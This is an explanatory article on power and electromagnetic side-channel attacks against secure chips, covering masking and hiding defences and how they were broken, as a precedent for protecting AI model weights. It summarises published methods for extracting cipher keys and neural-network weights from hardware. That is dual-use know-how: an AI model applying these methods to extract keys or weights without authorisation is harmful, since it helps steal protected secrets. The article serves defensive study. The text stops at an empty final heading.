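# Masking and hiding countermeasures in secure chips as a precedent for protecting AI model weights

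## How chips leak secrets, and who might measure them

Secure chips sit in bank cards, passports, phones and servers. Each one holds a secret key, a number it uses to encrypt or sign data, which is meant never to leave the chip. Modern ciphers protect the key well against anyone who sees only the chip's inputs and outputs. But a working chip also draws current, gives off radio waves and takes time, and all three can vary with the data inside it. A side channel is a physical or timing effect of a computation that carries information about the data processed. In June 1998, the cryptographer Kocher announced that a new analysis of power use had worked on every smartcard his group had tried, and that the group did not believe any card on the market was immune (Kocher, 1998).

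Chip designers responded with two main kinds of defence. Masking splits each secret value into random parts, called shares, so that no single share depends on the secret. Hiding leaves the data unchanged but makes the signal an attacker needs weaker, noisier or harder to locate in time. Researchers have repeatedly broken both.

AI developers now also have a secret to protect, the weights of their models. These are the numbers learned in training that determine what a neural network computes. Training can cost tens of millions of dollars, and the finished weights often run on hardware in other people's possession. This hardware includes edge devices, which run a model locally for a user or in the field, and rented servers with accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Vendors sell hardware protections for weights in both places. The older record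 on secure chips justifies caution about these protections to the extent that the two problems are alike, and they have much in common at the level of the transistor.

### Why power use depends on data

Most digital chips consist of logic gates built from complementary pairs of transistors, a design called CMOS. A gate draws very little current while its input holds steady. When the input flips between 0 and 1, both transistors conduct for an instant, the gate charges or discharges the wiring behind it, and the current jumps. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Non-Invasive Passive Side-Channel Analysis* (2022) identifies this switching as the main cause of leakage through power use. Which gates switch depends on the data. For example, *Introduction to differential power analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2011) notes that more transistors may switch when a chip adds two bytes full of 1s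 than when it adds 1 to 0. The moving charge also produces electromagnetic radiation, so an antenna can pick up similar information without a connection to the power supply.

Some leaks are large enough to see by eye. One common way of computing with an RSA key squares a number for every bit of the key and adds a multiplication only where the bit is 1. On a device that Kocher and colleagues measured, multiplications drew more power than squarings, so the key could be read from the pattern of tall and short peaks in power use. Programmers can remove most such leaks by writing code whose sequence of steps does not depend on the key. The data values themselves still affect power use, but this effect is much smaller, and noise usually hides it in any one measurement.

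### From many traces to one key

A trace is one recording of a side channel during one run of a computation. Kocher and colleagues recorded 4,000 traces from a smartcard encrypting random messages with AES, the standard modern cipher, under a fixed key. At one chosen moment, the power readings averaged 120 on a scale from 0 to 255, with a standard deviation of about 10.7. The researchers knew the key, so they could work out one bit that the card was handling at that moment and sort the traces by it. The readings averaged 116.9 when the bit was 1 and 121.9 when it was 0.

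A gap of 5 units is only half the ordinary scatter, so a single reading is almost useless for determining the bit. But the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings. With about 2,000 traces in each group, the error in the gap is about 0.3 units, so the gap is roughly fifteen times the error. With enough traces, even the effect of a single transistor would be detectable.

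An attacker does not know the key and so cannot sort the traces correctly at the outset. In 1999 Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, in *Differential Power Analysis*, published the way round this, which is to guess. Early in an AES encryption the chip combines each byte of the message with one byte of the key and looks up the result in a public table:

v = S[x ⊕ k]

Here x is the known message byte, k the secret key byte, ⊕ a bit-by-bit combination and S the table. A byte has only 256 possible values, so the attacker can try every k. Each guess predicts a bit of v for every trace, sorts the traces into two groups and yields a difference:

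D(k) = (average of traces with predicted bit 1) − (average of traces with predicted bit 0)

A wrong guess sorts the traces more or less at random, so D(k) approaches zero as traces accumulate. The right guess sorts them correctly, and D(k) settles at the real gap. In the smartcard experiment, the first key byte was 103, and the curve for 103 stood out clearly from its neighbours. The attacker can use the same traces to recover each of the key's sixteen bytes separately, which takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, whereas an ordinary attack that tries whole keys would take up to 2^128. *Power Side Channels in Security ICs* (Zhang, Vega and Taylor, 2016) calls this a divide-and-conquer strategy.

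The 1999 paper uses DES, an older cipher, as its example and reports extracting keys from almost 50 products. The same group later extracted a complete AES key from a reprogrammable chip in 125 seconds, including measurement and calculation.

Differential power analysis, in the broad sense, is any statistical comparison of many traces with predictions made from guesses at a small part of the secret. The version most common today is correlation power analysis, which Brier, Clavier and Olivier, in *Correlation Power Analysis with a Leakage Model*, proposed as a repair to the original. Wrong guesses are not always as harmless as the simple account suggests: for one table in DES, they showed, a wrong key guess predicts the target bit correctly in 56 cases out of 64 and so produces a false peak of its own. Their remedy was to predict the power drawn by a whole data word. They modelled it as

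P = a·H + noise

where H is the number of bits that flip and a is a constant of the device. The attacker computes H for each guess and keeps the guess whose predictions correlate best with the measurements.

### The same logic in a neural network

A neural network consists of many small units called neurons, each of which computes

y = f(w·x + b)

The neuron multiplies its inputs x by its weights w, adds a constant b (the bias) and passes the sum through a simple function f. Someone who feeds the network its inputs knows x and wants w. Like S[x ⊕ k] in the cipher, the product w·x mixes a known number with a fixed secret one, and the chip has to compute it. Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019), in *CSI NN*, used correlation analysis on this multiplication. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, draw the parallel explicitly, with inputs in place of the message and weights in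 place of the key.

The method does not carry over perfectly from cipher keys to model weights. A cipher's table scrambles its input, so a key guess that is wrong by one bit gives largely unrelated predictions. *SoK*, a survey of this research by Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024), explains that multiplication does not scramble its input in this way, and several candidate weights can predict the same power use. There are also more candidates, since a weight in the common 32-bit format has about four billion possible values, compared with 256 for a key byte.

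Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026), in *Guess My Weight*, got past that obstacle by searching the leading bits of the number first and refining only the promising regions. They attacked an unprotected network with 67 weights, running on a microcontroller of the kind found in small appliances. After 50,000 practice traces with known weights, they recovered every bit of one unknown weight in 99% of trials with 171 traces, and in every trial with 263 or more. The conditions favored the attacker, because practice and attack used the same physical board and the target was the first weight of the first layer, whose input the attacker chooses directly. Inputs to later layers depend on earlier weights, which an attacker must recover first.

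The most obvious difference between the two secrets is size. An AES-128 key has sixteen bytes, while large models have billions of weights, and Horváth and colleagues note that most published demonstrations cover a single block of nine weights. Accelerators also perform many multiplications at once, so an attacker trying to measure one picks up the others as noise. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) describes how the attacker must therefore either guess all the weights in use at one moment together or measure so locally that one arithmetic unit dominates the signal.

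### Three positions for an attacker

A chip's owner is best placed to measure it. Batina and colleagues consider a buyer who legally acquires a device containing a neural network, can run it on any input and wants the details that the maker has kept secret. This buyer has unlimited time and can buy a second unit to practise on. Someone other than the owner could also carry out the attack, such as the hospital employee Horváth and colleagues imagine attaching a sensor to a portable ultrasound machine. Smartcard attackers typically have this kind of physical access too, and the evidence from key-holding chips applies most directly here.

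A cloud operator also has physical access, but to a server running someone else's model. NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI accelerators, treats the operator as a possible adversary. For AI labs that run dedicated machines, its documentation places the infrastructure's owner outside the trust boundary and the lab's own administrators inside it. An operator or its staff could in principle attach instruments, but measuring a GPU closely often requires removing its cooling, which is conspicuous and can make the chip overheat.

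Some signals reach further. Maia, Xiao and colleagues learned the structure of a network from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable, using a $3 sensor. In the *Kraken* experiments, Horvath and colleagues detected leakage from 100 cm away, through glass, while a consumer GPU ran a small language model. They call that part of their work exploratory, and detecting that a signal depends on the weights falls far short of reading billions of them. The 2022 survey cites an attack that recovered cipher keys from 15 metres away, which was possible because the chip's own radio transmitter was broadcasting the leakage.

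The remaining position requires no physical access. Another tenant of the same server, or malicious software on the same device, shares hardware with the victim and can observe how the victim's work affects it. *Cache Telepathy* (2018) exploited the processor's cache, a small fast memory that programs share. For one well-known image network, timing measurements on the cache cut the number of possible architectures from more than 10^35 to 16, but they did not reveal the weights. Power analysis is sometimes possible from this position too. Where customers share one reprogrammable chip, as some clouds allow, a tenant can configure circuits that sense small voltage drops caused by a neighbour, which gives a rough power trace.

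### Weights at rest, in transit and in use

Protection also depends on whether the weights are stored, moving or in use. Ordinary encryption suits weights at rest in storage and weights in transit across a network or between chips, since nobody needs to compute with them in either state. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* describes a server setup in which the model travels encrypted and a key service releases the key only after the machine passes attestation, where the hardware signs a statement of what it is and what software it runs. Makers of edge devices commonly disable ports that could be used to copy the memory.

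Encrypting data can still leave the pattern of traffic visible. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices* (2019) accurately reconstructed network architectures from the memory addresses a GPU accessed and from events on the link between the GPU and the processor, without using the values transferred.

Weights are harder to protect while they are in use. To multiply by a weight, an arithmetic unit needs the weight, or at least shares of it, as electrical signals, and those signals switch transistors. Batina and colleagues assumed the ports were closed, so they attacked the computation. Vendors do claim to protect data in use, and NVIDIA promises in *Confidential AI Solutions* to safeguard it even from the host infrastructure provider. NVIDIA's protection relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor feature meant to keep code and data secret from the machine's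 own operating system and operator. The TEE controls which software may read the memory, but it does not by itself change how much current a multiplication draws.

### What counts as a break

A threat model specifies which attackers and methods a protection should withstand. From here on, a "break" means a published demonstration that a protection fails under its claimed threat model. Most neural-network attacks published so far are not breaks, because they show that unprotected chips leak weights, and no vendor had promised otherwise. The general threat model in the survey by Horváth and colleagues assumes a device without countermeasures, and in 2019 Batina and colleagues knew of no public neural-network implementation that had any.

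An attack can also succeed by a method that the vendor excluded from its security claim. NVIDIA's white paper on its H100 accelerator, for example, lists in-scope and out-of-scope threats separately. An out-of-scope attack does not disprove the vendor's claim, but it may matter just as much to a customer who fears that kind of attacker. Gu (2026) names the lack of public specifications as an obstacle to judging NVIDIA's GPU protection under its stated threat model.

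Many papers report that an attack has become easier or harder, rather than that it has succeeded or been ruled out. *Kraken* recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small network on an unprotected GPU with a few hundred thousand traces or fewer per weight, where an earlier attack on slower general-purpose GPU cores had needed millions. Countermeasures make attacks harder. Brier and colleagues wrote that any one of the defences of their day, used alone, merely raised the effort and expertise an attack required. Under the square-root rule, noise ten times as strong calls for about a hundred times as many traces. That may be a tolerable delay for someone who can leave a purchased device running on a bench for a month, but it may put the weights out of reach for a technician with an hour alone beside a server.

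## Masking: splitting a secret into random shares

Differential power analysis relies on predicting a value that the chip handles. Masking changes the computation so that the chip never handles that value directly. Before processing a secret, a masked chip draws a random number, uses it to split the secret into shares, and then computes only with the shares.

The most common form, Boolean masking, splits values with XOR, the operation written ⊕ in the cipher formula above. XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Suppose the secret is the byte 0x5A (0x marks a number in base 16) and the random mask is 0x3C:

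| | Base 16 | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | 0x5A | 0101 1010 |
| Mask, stored as share 1 | 0x3C | 0011 1100 |
| Secret ⊕ mask, stored as share 2 | 0x66 | 0110 0110 |

The chip stores the shares 0x3C and 0x66, which XOR to the secret 0x5A, but 0x5A itself appears nowhere. On the next run the chip draws a new mask, such as 0xE1, and the shares become 0xE1 and 0xBB. Over many runs each share takes all 256 values equally often, whatever the secret is. If an attacker sorts traces by a predicted bit of the secret, the difference between the two group averages now shrinks toward zero for every guess, including the right one.

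A designer can use more than two shares. With d shares, the chip draws d − 1 random bytes as the first shares and sets the last share so that all d XOR to the secret. Anyone who learns only d − 1 shares knows nothing about the secret. The masking order is the largest number of intermediate values an attacker can combine without learning anything about the secret, so d shares give order d − 1 at best, and the two-share example is first-order masking.

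Chari and colleagues at IBM and Goubin and Patarin, who worked for a smartcard maker, independently proposed masking in 1999. In *DES and Differential Power Analysis*, Goubin and Patarin (1999) observed that the attack needs an intermediate value that depends on only a few key bits, in practice fewer than 32, and they rewrote DES so that no such value appeared. They claimed only a restricted, "local" guarantee, which covered an attacker who looks for predictable deviations in averaged power curves.

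### Computing without reassembling the secret

Shares are useful only if the chip can encrypt with them. Some operations are easy because they are linear, which means that applying them to each share and XORing the results gives the same answer as applying them to the secret. For example, rotating a byte one place to the left turns 0x5A into 0xB4. It also turns the shares 0x3C and 0x66 into 0x78 and 0xCC, which XOR to 0xB4. Mixing in a known message byte is even easier, since the chip only has to XOR it into one share. Goubin and Patarin sorted the operations of DES into five kinds and could handle four of them this way. In a neural network, multiplying a weight by a known input is also linear, but the function applied to the sum usually is not.

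The fifth kind in DES is the table lookup, which is nonlinear. Ciphers need such steps, because an attacker could solve a purely linear cipher as a set of simultaneous equations. The basic nonlinear operation is AND, which gives 1 only when both input bits are 1. For two secret bits a and b, each in two shares, it expands to

a AND b = a₁b₁ ⊕ a₁b₂ ⊕ a₂b₁ ⊕ a₂b₂

The chip must add these four products without revealing a or b in an intermediate sum. If it added a₁b₁ and a₁b₂ first, the result would be a₁b, which leaks b by itself because it is always 0 when b is 0 and is 1 half the time when b is 1.

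In 2003 Ishai, Sahai and Wagner, in *Private Circuits*, gave a safe way to do the sum. With two shares, the chip draws a fresh random bit r and computes

c₁ = a₁b₁ ⊕ r

c₂ = a₂b₂ ⊕ ((r ⊕ a₁b₂) ⊕ a₂b₁)

The two results are shares of a AND b, because r cancels when they are XORed together. The brackets ensure that r is added first, which makes every partial sum random. Without r, the sum a₁b₂ ⊕ a₂b₁ would be 0 whenever a and b are both 0.

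Masking an AND gate with d shares requires d² products and d(d − 1)/2 fresh random bits, so the overhead grows quickly with the number of shares. Two shares need 4 products and 1 random bit, while six need 36 products and 15 random bits. For a circuit of n gates, the size of the masked version grows roughly as n·t², where t is the number of wires an attacker may observe. Generating random numbers quickly also takes chip area and energy, so later designers worked to reduce the number of random bits needed. *Circuit Masking*, a survey by Covic, Ganji and Forte (2021), reports that early schemes needed 36 random bits per multiplication at order five and later ones needed 11.

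Goubin and Patarin replaced each lookup table with larger tables that take both shares as input. The masked tables for DES took up 32 kilobytes, too much for the smartcards of 1999, but a more compact variant of the method fit in 512 bytes.

### What the proofs promise

Ishai and colleagues proved their construction secure against an attacker who places t needles on a chip's wires and reads t bits without error in each clock cycle. Here t represents the attacker's budget, since a probing station with five needles costs considerably more than a station with one. The proof uses simulation to show that someone without the secret could generate fake readings with exactly the same statistics as the t real ones, so the real ones carry no information about the secret. Their original construction uses 2t + 1 shares to withstand t probes.

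Power analysis is different because a trace contains signals from every wire at once, mixed with noise. A one-bit secret can be split into two shares, each written as +1 or −1 instead of 0 or 1. Their product is +1 if the secret is 0, because the shares are equal, and −1 if the secret is 1, because they differ. Each share averages zero in both cases, so an attacker has to multiply two readings from the same trace and average the products over many traces.

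The multiplication also multiplies the noise. If the noise in each reading has variance σ², and σ² is large, the noise in the product has a variance of about σ² × σ². The number of traces needed to average noise away is proportional to its variance. Continuing in this way to d shares gives

N ≈ c·(σ²)^d

where N is the number of traces and c is a constant that depends on the device and on how certain the attacker wants to be. Chari and colleagues first showed this exponential growth in 1999, for a simple attack on one bit. Duc, Faust and Standaert, in *Making Masking Security Proofs Concrete*, extended it to attackers in general under two conditions. There must be enough noise, and the leakage must be independent, meaning that the signal from each share depends on that share alone.

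Suppose an engineer makes the noise ten times as strong, which multiplies its variance by 100. An attacker then needs 100 times as many traces to extract the key from an unmasked chip, as under the square-root rule. The attacker needs 10,000 times as many for a chip with two shares and a million times as many for a chip with three. If extracting the key from the three-share chip took 1,000 traces before the change, it would now take about a billion.

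The gain disappears when noise is low, because an attacker can then read each share almost directly and XOR the results. The proof by Duc and colleagues goes through a simplified model that makes this easy to calculate. In any one trace, each share is either fully visible, with probability ε, or completely hidden. All d shares are visible together with probability ε^d, so an attacker needs about 1/ε^d traces:

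| Chance ε of seeing a given share | 1 share | 2 shares | 3 shares | 6 shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 64 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

Duc and colleagues also estimated how much noise masking needs to be effective. They simulated leakage at hundreds of noise levels and calculated how much information it carried about the key. The information fell with increasing noise at the rate the formula predicts only when the signal-to-noise ratio of each share (the variance of the signal divided by that of the noise) was below about 0.1.

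Designers use a simpler formula than the one in the theorem. For byte-sized values, the theorem applies only if each share leaks less than about 0.00003 bits per trace, which is a very demanding condition. Duc and colleagues believed that much of this strictness came from their method of proof, since simulated attacks followed the simpler formula, which doesn't include the condition. They call the simpler formula an "informal conjecture". Dziembowski, Faust and Skorski have since proved that one of the theorem's extra factors was unnecessary.

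### Higher-order analysis on quiet chips

Combining several shares in this way is called higher-order analysis. Statisticians call an average of single readings a first moment, and an average of products of two readings a second moment. First-order masking makes the first moments independent of the secret but leaves the second moments dependent on it. The attack works even if the chip handles both shares at once. For the one-bit secret, the combined signal is then +2 or −2 when the secret is 0 and always 0 when the secret is 1, so the mean is zero in both cases but the spread differs.

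The security guarantee of a first-order design therefore does not cover second-order attacks. Designers usually respond by adding shares, which helps only if the chip is noisy enough. Masure (2025), in *Side-channel Analysis of Cryptographic Implementations*, describes masking as noise amplification, and some processors have very little noise to amplify.

Bronchain and Standaert (2021), in *Breaking Masked Implementations with Many Shares on 32-bit Software Platforms*, tested this on two small processors common in embedded devices. They accepted that the masking had its full order and looked for ways to reduce the noise, mainly by using many points of each trace together. On the ARM Cortex-M0, they recovered a complete AES key from a six-share implementation with fewer than ten traces and a search through about four billion candidate keys. They concluded that masking on this processor was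 "close to ineffective". The attack was harder on the Cortex-M3, where breaking five shares took 1,000 traces and a search through about 18 trillion keys, which is still feasible for a determined attacker. In a 2020 public contest, they broke all the masked software versions of another cipher, including the one with eight shares; the others had three, four and six.

These results concern software on simple processors, which do little at any one moment besides the computation under attack. Larger chips with a lot of parallel activity may be noisier, in which case each extra share would add more protection.

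### Glitches

The other condition, independent leakage, failed early in hardware because of glitches, which are brief unintended changes in a signal before it settles. Signals travel along wires of different lengths and reach a gate at slightly different times, so the gate's output may flip several times within one clock cycle, and each flip draws current. Mangard, Popp and Gammel (2005), in *Side-Channel Leakage of Masked CMOS Gates*, pointed out that existing papers and patents assumed a masked gate switches at most once per cycle. They showed that this assumption is false for real circuits and that ordinary first-order analysis therefore works against masked circuits.

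The masked AND, for example, is secure only if r is added before the other terms. Software can impose that order by running one instruction after another. In hardware, all the XOR gates are connected at once, and if r arrives late, a gate briefly outputs a₁b₂ ⊕ a₂b₁, the sum the designer wanted to avoid. The final output is correct, but the current has already leaked information about both secrets.

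Tests on a manufactured chip confirmed the problem. Its masked AES circuit resisted attacks on stored values but not on the outputs of logic gates. In 2006, Mangard and Schramm traced the leakage in masked AES hardware to XOR gates in the multipliers and judged glitches the biggest practical threat to masked hardware. Fischer and Gammel (2005), in *Masking at Gate Level in the Presence of Glitches*, concluded that several known schemes were insecure because their mathematical models left out repeated switching.

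In 2006 Nikova, Rechberger and Rijmen proposed a repair called threshold implementations. They arranged each computation so that every separate block of logic lacks at least one share of each secret. With three shares, an AND becomes

c₁ = a₂b₂ ⊕ a₂b₃ ⊕ a₃b₂

c₂ = a₃b₃ ⊕ a₃b₁ ⊕ a₁b₃

c₃ = a₁b₁ ⊕ a₁b₂ ⊕ a₂b₁

The block for c₁ never receives a₁ or b₁. Because two of three shares reveal nothing, the block cannot produce a value that depends on a or b, whatever order its signals arrive in. This property is called non-completeness, and it requires a third share where two had seemed enough. The output shares must also remain evenly distributed, or the next step will start from biased shares. The three formulas above do not ensure this, so the designer has to add fresh randomness or use a different arrangement.

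Theorists also changed the attacker in their proofs. In the original probing model, the attacker's needle reads one settled value. In the robust probing model, which Covic and colleagues describe as covering physical defects such as glitches, a needle on a wire also picks up every stable signal that feeds into that wire. Designers can limit what it picks up by inserting registers, small memories that hold a value until the next clock tick and so stop glitches from spreading. Each layer of registers makes the computation take longer.

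### Processors that recombine shares

Software avoids the late arrival of r because it runs its instructions in order, but a processor can still combine shares in other ways. Suppose a register holds the share 0x3C and the program then loads the other share, 0x66, into the same register. The power drawn depends on how many bits flip, which is the number of 1s in 0x3C ⊕ 0x66. That XOR equals the secret, 0x5A, so four bits flip. An attacker who measures the power can therefore learn how many of the secret's bits are 1, even though the program never computed the secret.

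In 2014 Balasch and colleagues worked out how much such transitions weaken masking in general. A scheme proven secure only against leakage of the values themselves keeps about half its security order on a processor that also leaks transitions. First-order masking with two shares may then give no formal guarantee of protection. The team confirmed the pattern on two microcontrollers, with both handwritten and compiler-generated code.

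One fix is to roughly double the masking order, which takes about four times as much computation for each nonlinear step. Another is to clear registers between shares, but the programmer must then know every place the processor keeps old data, including internal registers the manufacturer may not document. Some masked software also stores all the shares of a value side by side in one register for speed, which relies on neighboring bits not affecting each other's power use.

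Duc and colleagues simulated two-share masking in which the shares were slightly dependent, because each share's signal also contained a weak contribution from the other. As the noise increased, exploiting even a small flaw eventually became the best way to recover the secret, and further noise then improved security only at the rate for an unmasked chip, rather than the higher two-share rate. At moderate noise levels, an attacker could still do better by combining the shares in the normal way, so imperfect masking retained some value. A laboratory that finds a weak first-order leak in a masked chip therefore also needs to find out how many traces an attacker would need to exploit it.

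### Proofs that failed at higher orders

Certification laboratories usually assess a product by attacking it, and their result may go out of date when attacks improve. Masure contrasts this with a security proof, which covers every attack within its model but may be too conservative. But in higher-order masking, several security arguments turned out to be wrong or incomplete even within their own models.

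In 2006 Schramm and Paar published a masking scheme for AES that they believed would work at any order. In 2007 Coron, Prouff and Rivain showed that an attacker could defeat it at any order by combining three intermediate values. Beyond a certain point, extra shares slowed the chip without forcing the attacker to combine more values.

Threshold implementations had a similar problem. Bilgin and colleagues extended them to higher orders in 2014, but in 2015 Reparaz presented two constructions that met the published conditions and still had second-order flaws. In 2019 Moos and colleagues examined the higher-order versions of four families of hardware masking, including threshold implementations. They found flaws in all four, attributed them to too little fresh randomness, and exploited some of them in experimental attacks. At low orders these attacks did not always need fewer traces than conventional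 ones, so the flaws were less serious in practice than in theory.

A common difficulty is combining gadgets securely. A gadget is a group of gates that does to shares what one ordinary gate does to plain bits. Designers prove that a gadget is secure, then build a cipher from thousands of gadgets. The proof for an AND gadget may assume that the shares of its two inputs are independent, but inside a cipher both inputs may come from the same earlier value and reuse the same random numbers. An attacker with one probe in each of two gadgets may then learn more than two probes should reveal.

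Researchers responded with stricter definitions, which Covic and colleagues set out in their survey. They count how many input shares someone would need in order to simulate what the attacker sees:

- Under non-interference, any set of up to t probes on a gadget needs at most one share of each input per probe. If the same input feeds several gadgets, the counts can add up until they cover all the shares.
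- Strong non-interference counts only probes inside the gadget. Probes on its outputs need no input shares, so dependencies stop there and designers can connect such gadgets freely. The disadvantage is that even simple linear steps need fresh randomness to qualify.
- Probe-isolating non-interference keeps share number one of every value apart from share number two, and so on, throughout the circuit. A probe on one output share depends only on input shares with the same number. Linear steps performed share by share meet this condition without any added randomness.

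Moos and colleagues also showed that a gadget that handles composition and glitches individually may fail when both are present, so designers have to address them together. *Hardware Private Circuits* (Cassiers and colleagues, 2021) presents hardware gadgets that remain secure when combined, even with glitches. A correct proof of this security establishes only how many values an attacker must combine. The number of traces the attacker needs to do so depends on the noise in the finished chip, which has to be measured.

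### Masked Kyber

Kyber is a method for two parties to agree on a secret session key, designed to resist quantum computers. The US standards agency NIST standardized it as ML-KEM. It is a good test of what masking can do today because its designers and attackers had two decades of research to draw on.

Kyber is also awkward to mask. Its long-term secret is a list of numbers between 0 and 3,328, which designers split by addition instead of XOR. For example, 5 could become 2,000 and 1,334, which add up to 3,334, and subtracting 3,329 gives 5 again. The message inside each Kyber ciphertext is a string of bits, for which XOR shares are more natural. A masked chip has to convert between the two kinds of shares without reassembling the secret.

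*A Second-Order Side-Channel Attack on Masked Kyber768* reports a test by Ledger Donjon, the security team of Ledger, which makes hardware wallets for cryptocurrency. The team attacked a public first-order implementation running on a Cortex-M4 processor. They recorded 100,000 runs and found no single moment that depended on the secret, so the masking met its first-order claim, but each share leaked clearly on its own. By combining the signals from the two shares, the team recovered a secret number after about 200 traces, compared with 40 for an unprotected implementation.

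Masking therefore multiplied the trace count by only five, which is consistent with the noise law for a chip whose shares leak strongly. The figure of 200 excludes the work of learning where the signals occur and how they depend on the secret. The team's first attempt, which used a simpler model of the leakage, failed. Since the implementation was meant to provide only first-order protection, the result is not a break as defined above. Ledger Donjon recommends combining masking with other defences, such as shuffling.

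In *Full Secret Key Recovery of First-order Masked Crystals-Kyber implementation*, Ben El Haj Soulami, Connan and Duquesne (2026) recovered a whole key from a first-order masked design in simulation. They describe their setting as very noisy, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.67. In simulations by Duc and colleagues, however, masking started to help only when the ratio fell below about 0.1, so the key recovery result applies mainly to chips with clear signals.

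More shares should make such attacks much harder. Dubrova, Ngo and Gärtner, in *Breaking a Fifth-Order Masked Implementation of CRYSTALS-Kyber by Copy-Paste*, tried designs with two to six shares, also on a Cortex-M4. They trained neural networks to read the message directly from power traces without working out the individual shares. Training from scratch became harder as shares were added and had very little chance of success at order five, so for orders four and five they started each network with part of the one they had trained for the order below. The message has 256 bits, and an attacker who recovers all of them can compute the session key. Each attempt used four recordings:

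| Masking order | Shares | Single bits recovered | Whole messages recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 99.91% | 79% |
| 2 | 3 | 99.83% | 69% |
| 3 | 4 | 99.64% | 40% |
| 4 | 5 | 98.58% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 6 | 98.00% | 0.56% |

Fifth-order masking is less effective than the last column suggests, because the networks still read 98% of individual bits correctly. When Dubrova and colleagues repeated the measurement five times and took a majority vote on each bit, recovery of whole messages rose from 0.56% to 87%. They attribute much of this improvement to the masking itself. The chip draws new masks for every run, so the errors in different runs are largely independent and tend to cancel in the vote.

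The attacked software had an unusually strong signal. At one point it sets an entire word to all 0s or all 1s according to a single bit of a share, so one bit affects many transistors. The networks did have to combine six signals, one from each share, as the masking order requires, but the assumption that each signal would be noisy did not hold.

The experiment has two limitations. The researchers knew of no public higher-order version of Kyber, so they extended one procedure of a first-order implementation themselves, and their result does not refute anyone else's security claim. They also trained on 30,000 traces from the same device they later attacked. This second condition is fairly realistic, because anyone can use a device's public key to encrypt known messages and then record traces while the device decrypts them.

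Wang, Brisfors and Dubrova (2023) next attacked a higher-order implementation that other researchers had designed in response to earlier attacks. It processes many bits with each instruction, which normally makes the signal of any one bit harder to isolate. They found new weaknesses in the step that converts XOR shares into additive ones, and used these to recover both session keys and the long-term secret key.

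## Hiding: weakening or scattering the signal

The attack on the masked Kyber software needed so few traces because each share gave off a clear signal. Hiding weakens or scatters that signal without changing the data. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Non-Invasive Passive Side-Channel Analysis* divides the methods into those that conceal leakage in amplitude and those that conceal it in time. To conceal leakage in amplitude, a designer makes the signal small compared with the noise by balancing the circuit, filtering its power supply or adding random activity. To conceal it in time, the designer leaves the signal's size unchanged but makes it occur at an unpredictable moment, using random delays, an unsteady clock or shuffling, which runs independent operations in random order.

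### What a weaker signal costs the attacker

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the variance of the signal with the variance of the noise. The noise includes both electronic noise and the switching of transistors unrelated to the value under attack.

In correlation power analysis, the number of traces an attacker needs is proportional to 1/ρ², where ρ is the correlation between predictions and measurements, as Standaert (2016) explains in *Introduction to Side-Channel Analysis*. Zhang and colleagues give the textbook link between ρ and the SNR:

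ρ = ρ₀ / √(1 + 1/SNR)

Here ρ₀ is the correlation the attacker would see without noise, which depends on how well the attacker's model fits the chip. Combining the two gives

N ≈ (c / ρ₀²) · (1 + 1/SNR)

where N is the number of traces and c depends on how certain the attacker wants to be. When the SNR is well below 1, N is almost proportional to 1/SNR.

On the smartcard that Kocher and colleagues measured, one bit shifted the power reading by 5 units, and the overall standard deviation was 10.7. A two-valued signal with a gap of 5 has a variance of 2.5², or 6.25, and the remaining variance is about 108, so the SNR is about 0.058. If a hiding circuit shrank the gap to 0.5 units, the SNR would fall to about 0.00058 and the attacker would need about 95 times as many traces.

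To gain another factor of that size, the designer would have to shrink the gap tenfold again. In an example from Standaert, an attacker needs 10 traces to break an AES circuit that handles 8 bits at a time. A 32-bit circuit adds 24 bits of unrelated switching, which raises the number of traces to 40, and a 128-bit circuit raises it to 160. But the 32-bit circuit also costs about four times as much as the 8-bit one, so cost rises with security. An attacker with more computing power can also predict more than 8 bits at once, which turns part of the noise back into signal.

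Masking scales better than hiding on a noisy chip whose shares leak independently, because the number of traces an attacker needs then rises exponentially with the number of shares, while the chip's work grows far more slowly. Hiding usually multiplies the number of traces only by a fixed factor, though that factor can still be large. *Hardware Countermeasures against DPA* (Mangard, 2004) lets designers calculate how a combination of hardware defences changes the number of traces before paying for a test chip.

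### Dual-rail logic

Dual-rail logic uses two wires for each bit so that the amount of switching is the same for every value. The pair (0, 1) stands for 0 and the pair (1, 0) for 1. Before every step the circuit resets both wires to 0, and then exactly one of them rises, whatever the bit's value. If both wires need the same charge, the circuit draws the same power for a 0 as for a 1.

Tiri and colleagues proposed the first version aimed at power analysis in 2002, but it required custom-made gates. In 2004 Tiri and Verbauwhede introduced wave dynamic differential logic (WDDL), which produces the same switching pattern from standard AND and OR gates. A later test chip carried two AES circuits, one in WDDL and one in ordinary logic. The ordinary circuit leaked a key byte after 2,000 traces on average. Zhang and colleagues report that the WDDL circuit protected 5 of the 16 key bytes through 1.5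 million traces, and that the other 11 leaked after an average of 255,000 traces each. Recovering those 11 bytes therefore took roughly 130 times as many traces as in the ordinary circuit. WDDL also tripled the circuit's area and quadrupled its power use.

The remaining leakage came from imperfect routing. Two wires have the same capacitance only if they match in length, width and surroundings, and commercial design software did not support matching them this way. Small random differences in manufacturing make the capacitances differ even in a perfect layout. Reprogrammable chips give designers less freedom to place wires, and attackers broke a DES processor on one such chip, where nobody had tried to balance the WDDL wires.

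Balanced wires do not solve early propagation, a separate problem caused by signals that arrive early. If input a of an AND gate arrives before input b, the gate can output 0 at once when a is 0, because the answer is 0 whatever b is. When a is 1, the gate has to wait for b. One output wire rises in either case, but when it rises depends on a.

In 2006, Suzuki and Saeki distinguished the two causes in *Security Evaluation of DPA Countermeasures Using Dual-Rail Pre-charge Logic Style*. They called leakage from wire placement "incidental" because careful layout can reduce it. They called differences in arrival time partly "inevitable" because in a normal cipher circuit some signals pass through more gates than others before they meet.

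### Adding a mask to dual-rail logic

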